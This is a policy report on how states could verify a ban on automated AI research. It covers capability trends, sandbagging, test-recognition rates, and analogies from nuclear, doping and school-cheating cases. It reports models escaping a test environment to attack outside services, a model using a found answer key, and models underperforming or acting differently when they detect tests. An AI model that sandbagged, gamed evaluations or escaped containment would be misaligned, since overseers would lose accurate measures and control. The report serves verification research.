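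A rule could require developers to report the first day each model is used internally, what work it does and how much of the research it carries out. Existing laws cover internal use poorly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that they blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a company can run an operational internal system without incurring any obligations. If a ban on automated research copied the research exemption, it would exempt the activity it is meant to prohibit.

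Developers can object that such reports reveal their plans and methods. A report to a confidential register would reveal less than a public one, and it would need to include only dates, uses and test scores, which reveal little about how to build the model. A dishonest party could still leave a model out, but an employee would then have a specific false statement to report. The reporting duty would therefore be most useful alongside whistleblower protection, which IFP wants Congress to provide.

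**Published training results.** On 22 November OpenAI released a series of internal measurements that includes a model it had not yet released. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that all developers publish such a series. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

The metric is −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next, so a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical p of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that models began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

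A verifying party could follow this number without waiting for a release, but it covers only pre-training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the value hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Tracking it would have missed nearly all the progress that came from reasoning. Values from different developers are also hard to compare, because each developer splits text into tokens differently, and the sample of code is small.

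Pachocki concedes that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Microsoft then published a value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, measured on OpenAI's test data. Anthropic had not published its values by late November. Mowshowitz suspects the reason could be the rules on what a company may say just after a stock market listing.

OpenAI's series improved steeply in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The published numbers cannot show whether the two companies really differ.

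*Plan A* would remove most of the problem by making research open, so that outsiders could see what a company's own researchers see and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, thinks that checking a rule would then be almost trivial, since researchers at competing companies could see who was breaking it. For an earlier report, METR, where Cotra works, had to send companies narrow questions and justify each in advance, and could not simply ask them to describe their training process.

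She also states the main objections, which are that companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The argument for the plan is that secrecy drives a race more dangerous than these losses. That may persuade a government that already fears superintelligence, but it gives a government that expects to win the race little reason to agree. Cotra expects the world to end up with a more limited system of outside auditors.

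### Projects that nobody has declared

Verifiers can't test the models of an undeclared project, so they have no trajectory to study, as Scher noted of secret development. The project could affect a declared company's trajectory if it shared its methods with that company. Otherwise, verifiers would have to look for signs that someone has a stronger model than anyone admits to having.

One sign of a stronger, unreleased model would be a run of scientific results that no known model could produce. OpenAI's manuscripts would have been such a sign if the company had not announced where they came from. But mathematicians might have found such results themselves, or a laboratory might have used a known model with far more compute than usual. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough claim that companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. A covert project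 would also have good reason not to publish its results.

Software output is weaker evidence. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code, and its research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If writing code took no time, the team could spend all its time on the other work and at most double its research. A larger rise in code output would mean that some of the code contributes little or that the proportions are not fixed. A discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR makes this argument about Anthropic's figures. One participant adds that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. A country's total software output would also rise as ordinary programmers used commercial AI tools.

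An unusually capable cyberattack might expose a hidden model. Something close to this happened in July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, even though it had the logs. A foreign government would see only the intrusion, which might also be the work of skilled people or of a public model with its safeguards removed.

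A hidden model could also appear as a sudden jump in scores when a company releases it. But a jump of 14 points above the trend in released models could come from a company that had secretly doubled its rate of progress for a year, or from one that had always released its models a year late and then stopped delaying. Telling these cases apart would take evidence beyond the scores, such as training records. A careful violator would avoid the jump by releasing slightly better models at regular intervals.

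The absence of such signs is not very reassuring either. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data, that AI systems at OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. If he is right, a hidden model with high test scores might have little visible effect on the outside world. For foreign projects, IFP recommends better intelligence collection and ways to monitor compute without the other country's cooperation, neither of which requires seeing a model.

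## What if released models are made to look weaker than they are?

Even if a developer hands over every model for testing, the trajectory can be misleading when models score below their real ability. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. A developer can do this by, for example, submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. A model can also underperform without its developer's knowledge. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model might recognise a test for a dangerous skill such as hacking and do badly on purpose.

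Inspectors can expect more help when the developer did not arrange the low scores itself, because an honest developer wants to know what its model can do and so has reason to share records and run extra tests. A developer that did arrange them controls the weights, the training records and the staff who could expose it.

Some released models score low even though no one is hiding their abilities, because their safeguards make them refuse certain tasks. Unless it says otherwise, Anthropic reports results for the final version of a model, with safeguards, though it also has "helpful-only" versions without them. An agreement should require that any test where refusals could lower the score be run on the version without safeguards.

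### Why a violator would want low scores

Developers currently gain from high scores, which attract customers and investors, so testers mostly guard against exaggeration. A developer violating an agreement would gain from low scores, and some existing safeguards would no longer help. For example, Epoch AI takes some of its benchmark results from developers' own reports. Customers and competitors who try a model may notice if its developer exaggerated these results, but they have little reason to investigate a disappointing score.

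Commercial pressure limits how much a company can understate its models' capabilities, since it would struggle to sell a model that looks worse than its rivals'. This limit doesn't apply to a state project without customers.

### What a low score can show

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test result is only a lower bound on capability, because when a model fails a task, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, given it poor supporting software or allowed too few attempts. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one set of software flaws, though nobody was sandbagging. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

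A low score therefore cannot clear a party, although a high score can still count against it. Even a high score needs checking. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score reflected more than the research skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

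Sandbagging mainly weakens the evidence that a party is complying. In the earlier example with 1,000 parties, the absence of an alarm lowered the chance that a party was cheating from 5% to just under 1%. Suppose half of the cheating parties can make their models look normal, so that the test flags them only as often as it flags innocent parties. The absence of an alarm then lowers the chance only to 3%. If all of them can, the test is uninformative and the chance stays at 5%.

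Nobody seems to have overcome the lower-bound problem since 2024. Scher wrote in 2026 that setting an upper bound on a model's capabilities is "not currently feasible", though he cites Barnett and Thiergart for this and works at their institute. Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford reach a similar view with a different argument. They argue that if there is evidence that a model behaves differently in tests, a claim that it can do something still holds, but a claim that it stays below some limit may not.

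Inspectors may not need a true upper bound on a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the worry is human misuse, testers only have to get more out of a model than the people who might misuse it. Similarly, inspectors only need to know what the inspected party can get out of its own model. That is still a demanding standard, because the party's engineers built the model and may have used it for months.

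### What understatement does to the curve

If u is the number of points by which tests understate a model, then

measured capability = true capability − u

measured rate of progress = true rate − growth of u per year

Understating every model's capability by the same amount doesn't change the measured rate of progress, but it would still defeat an agreement that set a ceiling on capability. Plan A has such a ceiling, and Scher suggests that an agreement might require new models to score below a threshold on tests of AI research.

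Understatement that begins after signature is more useful to a violator. Suppose a party freezes its training compute, so that better methods alone should add about 7 ECI points a year (Ho and colleagues' 0.297 units). It then secretly doubles that rate with automated research. To look compliant, it needs the following understatement:

| Time since signature | True gain | Gain that looks normal | Understatement needed |
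|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 year | 14 points | 7 points | 7 points |
| 2 years | 28 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| 3 years | 42 points | 21 points | 21 points |

The tests would show a party that slowed down when it signed, which is what an honest party's results would show too.

The understatement has to keep growing, so it may become easier to detect. An understatement of 3.5 points is hard to separate from ordinary measurement error. At 7 points, a model that should score 68% on a test with the slope of ARC-AGI would score 32%. After two or three years, the model should be far more useful to the party's own staff than expected from its test results, and inspectors could notice this if they can observe how the staff use it.

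The same pattern could arise without cheating. If models underperform when they recognise a test, and newer models recognise tests more often, the understatement will grow with each generation and flatten the curve.

### How often models recognise tests

Developers and outside testers look for this in a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes statements that the model may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures from Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, and from OpenAI's replay of its staff's past coding tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7.

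| Model | Setting | Share of runs that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One of Anthropic's alignment tests | about 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
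| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

Because Apollo had only three days for its tests and the rates of recognition were high, it concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model either way.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic describes the rates of such recognition in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Its researchers have also looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, they found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

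Testers can also ask models directly whether a record comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell apart records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

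These scores measure what a model can notice when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. The scores are reliable only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that deliberately did badly on this test would seem less aware than it is.

It is less clear that recognising a test changes what models do. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In OpenAI's replay, Astra made 53% fewer serious missteps than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI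 excluded the tasks where either model mentioned a test. Astra's better behaviour in the replay therefore doesn't seem to come from voiced awareness of being tested.

Most of this evidence concerns misbehaviour, and a model that behaves better in a test doesn't necessarily score lower on mathematics. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, although that is better evidence about daily work than about formal tests. On present evidence, a verifying party should probably worry more about a developer with a motive to arrange low scores than about models that lower their own scores.

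### Stronger tests

Testers cannot yet count on noticing deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in adversarial tests, could do so undetected.

An accusation would also need evidence that other governments could follow. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) sets out a possible standard. In its game, one team prepares a set of models and a team of testers has to say which are sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. To win outright, the testers must be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model is sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any other model is. A referee must also rate their evidence at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The 50% limit would be too lenient for an agreement, because testers could win while thinking an innocent model as likely as not to be sandbagging.

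**Further training before the test.** Inspectors can train a copy of the model on tasks like those in the test, then test it on new ones. A little training may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply good examples. It fails for skills beyond human ability and for new kinds of solutions, since nobody has examples to train on. The most advanced research skills may be among these.

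The results would also be hard to interpret, because training can teach a model something new. A higher score afterwards does not prove that the model already had the ability. Inspectors could compare the gain with gains from the same training on the party's older models and on similar models from other developers. They would need access to the weights or would have to trust the developer to do the training.

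**Comparison with ordinary use.** Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving a model the same tasks in two settings, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and subtracting the results:

difference = score in test-like conditions − score in ordinary conditions

If a model scores 40% in test-like conditions and 65% in ordinary ones, the gap of 25 percentage points would suggest that it is underperforming in tests. Averaging the results across both settings cannot reveal this gap, however many tests are run, because a model that always succeeds in one setting and always fails in the other has the same average as a model that succeeds half the time in both.

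OpenAI's replay shows how inspectors might create the ordinary setting. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to its last step and had the new model write that step, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose Astra's replayed one 42.6% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. OpenAI counted missteps in the replays, but inspectors could count completed tasks instead.

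The replayed tasks imitate ordinary use well but not perfectly. Astra's outputs mentioned being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, though other models produced many of those sessions. Some tests, such as competitive benchmarks, have no counterpart in ordinary use. Public use also reveals little if the party sells a weaker version, so inspectors would need records of how the party's own researchers use the model, which developers guard closely.

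Inspectors who can see inside a model may be able to make it treat a test like ordinary use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they knew what to look for because they had created the difference themselves.

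**Confirming which model is under test.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running tests in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Inspectors could then check that the code and weights match those the developer uses day to day. MIRI's *Summary* of the report notes that this could catch an attempt to substitute a weaker model for the test.

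Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Even on a secure chip, the check shows only that the tested model matches one the developer has declared, so the developer could still be withholding a stronger model. The check also wouldn't detect a model that underperforms without the developer making it do so, because the weights would match. And since supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, inspectors would have to check that the software matches too.

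MIRI thinks testing methods might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress. Inspectors would then have to use each new method to retest the models a party had when it signed. Otherwise, the change of method would look like a jump in capability.

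## How well has inferring violations from results worked in other fields?

No AI agreement exists, so no government has accused another of violating one based on its models' scores. Officials in other fields have inferred violations from seismic waves, blood samples and school tests. In the seismic and school cases, someone later checked the inference with a better measurement.

### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

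The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for more than a decade, but both said they would respect the limit. American officials could not measure Soviet explosions on site, so they estimated each explosion's size, or yield, from seismic waves that reached stations in other countries. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the general formula:

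M = A + B × log(Y) + bias correction

M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. American scientists derived their values for A and B from explosions of known yield, many of them in Nevada.

This has the same form as Ho and colleagues' formula for AI models, C = k × ln(F) + b. Yield corresponds to training compute, and the bias correction corresponds to b because it covers the factors other than the explosion's size that affect the reading.

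The correction is needed because the rock under the two test sites differs. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. The same explosion therefore produced a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units when measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. If B is 0.8 (an assumed value), ignoring a difference of 0.35 makes a Soviet explosion look 2.7 times as large as it was. Even a correction that is 0.1 too small makes a lawful 150-kiloton test look like a 200-kiloton test.

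In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation". Its critics blamed the method used to convert seismic magnitudes into yields. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Physics Today, 1987), Evernden and Marsh argued that people who ignored the difference between the US and Soviet test sites had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly claimed that Moscow was cheating.

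The accusers thought the correction itself was political. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration introduced it in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and tests that had looked like 300 kilotons then counted as compliant. A government that wants to keep a treaty does have a motive to choose a lenient baseline, but the geological evidence did not depend on anyone's view of Soviet behaviour. For example, researchers had measured unusually high heat flow under the western United States, and had found that surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock, did not show the same difference between the sites. Several government panels recommended a larger correction over the following decade.

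The Office of Technology Assessment also looked at the whole set of tests instead of the few largest readings. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a central estimate above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will push about half of its readings above the limit. The six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 had estimated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153, using a correction of 0.35. Including surface-wave measurements where available lowered the average to 150, which is what one would expect from a country testing up to the limit but not beyond it.

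The accusers' second argument resembles the one from capability trajectories. About two years after the treaty was signed, the largest explosions at the Kazakh site became markedly bigger. If the Soviets had been testing at the limit before then, they must have been exceeding it afterwards. But the same pattern had occurred there in the two years before the treaty, and the increase could have innocent explanations. The Soviets may have moved their large tests from their Arctic site, and some people suspected that the official American method of estimating yields had changed.

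Officials at the time said that seismic estimates of a nuclear test's yield were uncertain by a factor of two. The Defense Department told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this misleading, because a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. The chance that three such explosions would all measure 150 or less was about 1 in 64,000. A country that cheats can't control whether random error makes a test look smaller or larger, so each further test adds to its risk of exposure.

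A systematic error is different because it has the same effect on every test. If the American correction had been too large and the Soviets had known it, they could have exceeded the limit repeatedly by a corresponding amount.

Most of the error in an AI baseline is probably exploitable in this way. If the baseline is too high, a developer that has measured its own methods internally could work out how much forbidden progress it could make without exceeding the baseline.

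The remedy for the seismic bias was to measure some explosions at the test site and use the results to calibrate the distant stations. The American technique, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismic methods could match that accuracy at a calibrated site, but were only accurate to within a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration. It also pointed out that calibration, which the Soviets proposed in July 1987, would improve the estimates of past explosions, so a country that had been cheating would have had little reason to offer it.

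In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries each measured an explosion at the other's site. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated the yield of the Soviet explosion from seismic waves, using curves that seismologists had derived beforehand. They got 113 kilotons, close to the on-site measurements. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the success of the experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990.

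The explosion supported the larger bias correction, and with that correction the case for a violation largely disappears, though one explosion cannot prove that every earlier test was lawful. The seismic stations had recorded the waves well enough, but the accusation came from how those recordings were converted into estimates of explosive yield.

### Blood values in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009 to detect doping through its effects on the body rather than by finding the drug itself. The passport's blood module tracks haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of young red blood cells. Transfusions and the hormone EPO, which both improve endurance, alter these values.

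A single limit for everyone would work badly, because some clean athletes naturally have high haemoglobin and a doped athlete with a low natural level could stay under the limit. The passport therefore uses a Bayesian model. It begins with the range found among athletes in general and moves towards the individual's own range as samples accumulate. In simplified form:

expected value = (m/v + n × x/w) / (1/v + n/w)

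Here m is the average among athletes and v is the variance between them. The athlete has given n earlier samples with an average of x, and w is the normal variance from one sample to the next. The expected value starts at m when there are no earlier samples and gets very close to x after many.

Suppose athletes average 15 grams per decilitre with a standard deviation of 1, and one athlete's samples vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. (These are invented but plausible values.) If this athlete's earlier samples averaged 14, the range that should contain 99% of clean results narrows as follows:

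| Earlier samples | Expected value | 99% range for the next sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 12.1 to 17.9 |
| 1 | 14.2 | 12.5 to 15.9 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 12.6 to 15.5 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 12.7 to 15.4 |

A reading of 15.7 would not stand out in a newcomer, but it would after four samples. Most of the improvement comes from the first few samples.

The passport must have a specificity of 99%, so a clean athlete's result should trigger a flag at most 1% of the time. That still produces many false flags across thousands of athletes, so a flag only starts a review. An expert who does not know the athlete's name looks for other causes, such as altitude training, illness or a badly handled sample. If doping seems likely, two more experts examine the profile. The case goes forward only if all three agree after considering the athlete's explanation. An athlete can therefore be banned without a positive drug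 test, but only after the experts have judged that doping explains the unusual result better than anything else.

The slope ratio uses the same idea, comparing a developer with its own past. This is much harder than with the passport, because a healthy adult's haemoglobin stays around the same level for years, while an AI developer's scores are expected to rise and the verifying party has to know how fast.

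Race results resemble capability scores more closely. Sports scientists have suggested tracking athletes' performances over time and testing those who improve unusually fast. Unusually fast improvement alone wouldn't justify a ban, because better training, better shoes or recovery from an injury can also cause it. The results only help testers decide which athletes to test, since the number of blood and urine tests is limited. Scher gives measured capability much the same role.

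### Altered school tests in Chicago

From 1996, a Chicago public school could be put on probation if too few of its pupils met the national standard in reading on a multiple-choice test, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score on the test to move up. Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. *Rotten Apples*, a 2003 paper by the economists Jacob and Levitt, described a way to identify these teachers from the test results.

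They used two indicators. The first was an unexpected rise in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, because pupils keep what they have learned but not the marks a teacher gave them. They ranked every class's gain against the others in the same subject, grade and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

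A class with the largest gain one year and the smallest the next would score 2.

The second indicator was a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for improbable blocks of identical answers, such as fifteen weak pupils getting the same five hard questions right. They also checked how similar the answers were across the whole test, whether that similarity was concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

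Neither indicator is strong evidence by itself. The method depends on the two being almost unrelated in honest classes. If they were completely unrelated, about 2.5 classes in 1,000 would be in the top 5% on both by chance. The actual number was between 11 and 13. Jacob and Levitt compared the number of such classes with the number they would expect from the middle of the distribution, where there should be few cheats. This let them estimate how many classes had cheated without deciding whether any particular class had. They estimated that 1.1 to 2.1% of classes cheated on a given subject test, and that about 4 to 5% cheated on at least one of the four tests each year.

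They then tested the method on cases where they knew the answer, and it missed much of the cheating but rarely flagged honest teaching. When they assigned real pupils to imaginary classes at random, it found no cheating. When they altered six answers for half of a class, it caught the change less than 60% of the time, and when they altered three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught only 4%. A teacher who honestly raised scores by six questions for half of the class triggered the test only 2% of the time.

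The strongest check came in spring 2002, when the school system let them choose more than 100 classes to retest under supervision a few weeks after the ordinary test. The table shows the average gain since the previous year on the ordinary test and then on the retest.

| Type of class | Reading, ordinary test | Reading, retest | Maths, ordinary test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
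| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gain and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average gain in the city was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths. Randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points on the retest.

The suspected cheats had gained 30.0 points in maths and the apparently good teachers 28.8, so the gains alone would not have distinguished the two groups. The retest showed that most of the second group's gain was real. The school system used the retest results to begin disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

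### What an AI agreement would share and lack

| | Nuclear tests | Biological passport | Chicago schools | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Rock that stays the same | The athlete's own stable values | Other classes in the same year | A rate of progress that changes with methods |
| Observations | More than 200 Soviet tests in about 14 years | Repeated samples from thousands of athletes | More than 40,000 yearly class records | A few record-setting models per party each year |
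| Independent check | Measurement at the site | Expert review of the profile | Supervised retest | Laboratory records and interviews, if inspectors get them |
| Consequence | Public accusation and delayed ratification | Possible ban after review | Discipline after the retest | For negotiators to decide |

An AI agreement would share some of the helpful conditions. Inspectors can put the results of different tests on a common scale and compare each party with its own past. They can also combine several measures, as seismologists did to reduce their random error. The parties could calibrate the baseline with the smaller comparison models described earlier, much as the superpowers measured explosions at each other's sites.

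However, a calibration for AI would not last. The rock under Semipalatinsk was the same in 1976 and 1988, so measuring an explosion in 1988 helped analysts interpret the older records. The comparison models would describe a developer's methods only in the year it trained them. By the next year b would have risen, and the dispute is about whether it rose too fast. The verifying party would therefore need new measurements for every generation of models.

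The lack of comparable cases is just as serious. Jacob and Levitt could learn what honest classes look like because thousands of them sat the same test in the same year. Perhaps ten developers would matter to an AI agreement, and they differ in size, methods and distance from the frontier. If developers cheated at a rate of 5%, we would expect fewer than one cheater among the ten, and there would be no distribution of honest results to compare a suspect with. Each developer also produces few results. The Soviet Union carried out about 15 nuclear tests a year, several times the number of record-setting models that OpenAI or Google releases.

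The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the yield of underground nuclear tests, which seismologists could estimate, so an accurate estimate showed whether a test broke the limit. If a treaty banned only automated AI research, an accurate capability score would not show whether that research caused a model's gains, just as a fast race time does not show whether the runner doped.

A retest would not reveal that automated research was the cause either. The altered marks in Chicago disappeared under supervision because the pupils had not learned anything. A model improved by automated research really is better, so it will do just as well on a second test.

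The second Chicago indicator is a more promising model. A verifying party could combine an unexplained gain with a separate sign of automation, such as a sharp rise in the compute a developer uses to run its own models for research. A human discovery should produce the gain without that rise. The verifying party would have to get the second sign from company records and know how often the two occur together in laboratories that comply. There are so few laboratories that it could hardly estimate this from data, so it would have to rely on judgement, much as the passport relies on its experts.

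The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's explosions 14 years after they signed their treaty, and the old seismic records were still usable. Records of AI progress might not stay usable that long because the methods change so quickly. The transformer, for example, did not exist 14 years before the Shenzhen summit.

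## What should follow from an unexplained gain?

A verifying party could treat an unexplained gain as proof of a violation, as a reason to inspect, or as one piece of evidence to weigh with others. If the ban covers only automated research, the gain cannot be proof, because a lawful human discovery could explain it. Even under a general halt, an error in the baseline could have produced it. In sport and in the Chicago schools, unusual results mainly helped officials decide whom to examine, and a capability trajectory is also better suited to deciding whom to inspect than to establishing a violation.

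### Thresholds for asking and for punishing

A false accusation punishes a party for good research. It could also end the agreement if the accused party leaves or its rivals resume their own development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists penalties for serious violations, ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attacks. A missed violation gives the cheating party a lead and leaves the others less time to respond when they find out.

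Suppose a response costs c if the party is innocent and avoids a loss of b if it is cheating. If p is the chance that it is cheating, the response is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

The table uses invented figures for the burden of each step, where one unit is the burden on an innocent party of answering a question. Each row gives the burden and benefit that its step adds to those above it.

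| Response | Cost if innocent (c) | Loss avoided if cheating (b) | Respond if the chance of cheating exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Inspect records and interview staff | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Impose sanctions | 300 | 100 | 75% |

In the earlier example, 5% of parties cheated, and an alarm from a test with a 38% false alarm rate raised the chance that a party had cheated to 11%. That justifies only a question. With a false alarm rate of 14%, the chance would be 25%, enough to justify an inspection. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% before an alarm alone could justify sanctions.

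Different values would change the thresholds but not their order, as long as c grows faster than b from one step to the next. That seems likely, because a party can easily recover from an unnecessary question but perhaps not from unjustified sanctions.

It may also help to separate inspection from enforcement. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with nuclear safeguards but mostly leaves enforcement to states. An AI inspectorate that worked the same way could ask questions freely, because asking would not commit any government to a penalty.

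### From a question to a repeated training run

Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity when evidence leaves it unclear whether a party complied. These range from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns of data centres and partial penalties. An unexplained gain could lead to four steps before any penalty.

The verifying party would first ask the other party what caused the gain. An innocent party may have a simple explanation, such as a teacher model it forgot to declare or more computation used for each answer. Giving this explanation exposes almost no secrets. It also establishes little beyond what the party claims, and according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace external oversight. But it commits the party to an account that inspectors can check later.

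The planned US-China incident channel is not an obvious place for such questions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A better model is the permanent consultative commission used in arms control, a standing group of experts who deal with ambiguities as they arise. If questions are routine there, receiving one does little damage to a party's reputation.

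If a new method explains the gain, the party could disclose it in confidence to a few inspectors, who could judge whether it is plausible and roughly how large a gain it should bring. They would still not know who found it. Disclosure may also expose the most valuable secret, because a method can be short enough to remember. Baker and colleagues would limit the output of a compliance test to a yes or no where possible. They warn that a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm, while a large model's weights may take terabytes. Limiting what leaves a secure facility therefore protects weights much better than methods.

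As an alternative, Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, favours cryptographic proofs that let outsiders check a claim without seeing weights or data. Such a proof might show that a declared program produced a declared result, but it could hardly show that a person, rather than an AI, had the idea for the program.

Interviews and records are the most direct evidence on that question. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But a competitor who read the experiment logs, code changes and messages would also learn the party's research plans and its failed experiments, which can be worth nearly as much as the successes. The party's own employees could limit this by searching the records first, or an AI system could screen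 them and report only signs of a violation. Inspectors would then have to trust the employees or the system.

The records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might need to store sensitive data for only a few days if nothing looks wrong, but a capability trajectory may take a year to look suspicious. On their assumptions about prices, storing everything a model reads and writes for a year would cost only about 0.2% as much as running the model.

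Another measure Scher lists is to have developers register their research plans before they start. A dated plan would support a later claim that people had the idea, though an AI system might have written the plan.

The last and most demanding step is to repeat part of the declared training. The party would declare its code, its data and the state of the model at many points in the run. Inspectors could then pick a stretch at random, rerun it from its declared starting state, and check whether the declared code and data produce the declared end state. They would do this on what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have physically secured. Much information can enter the cluster, but only the verdict and perhaps a few details can leave.

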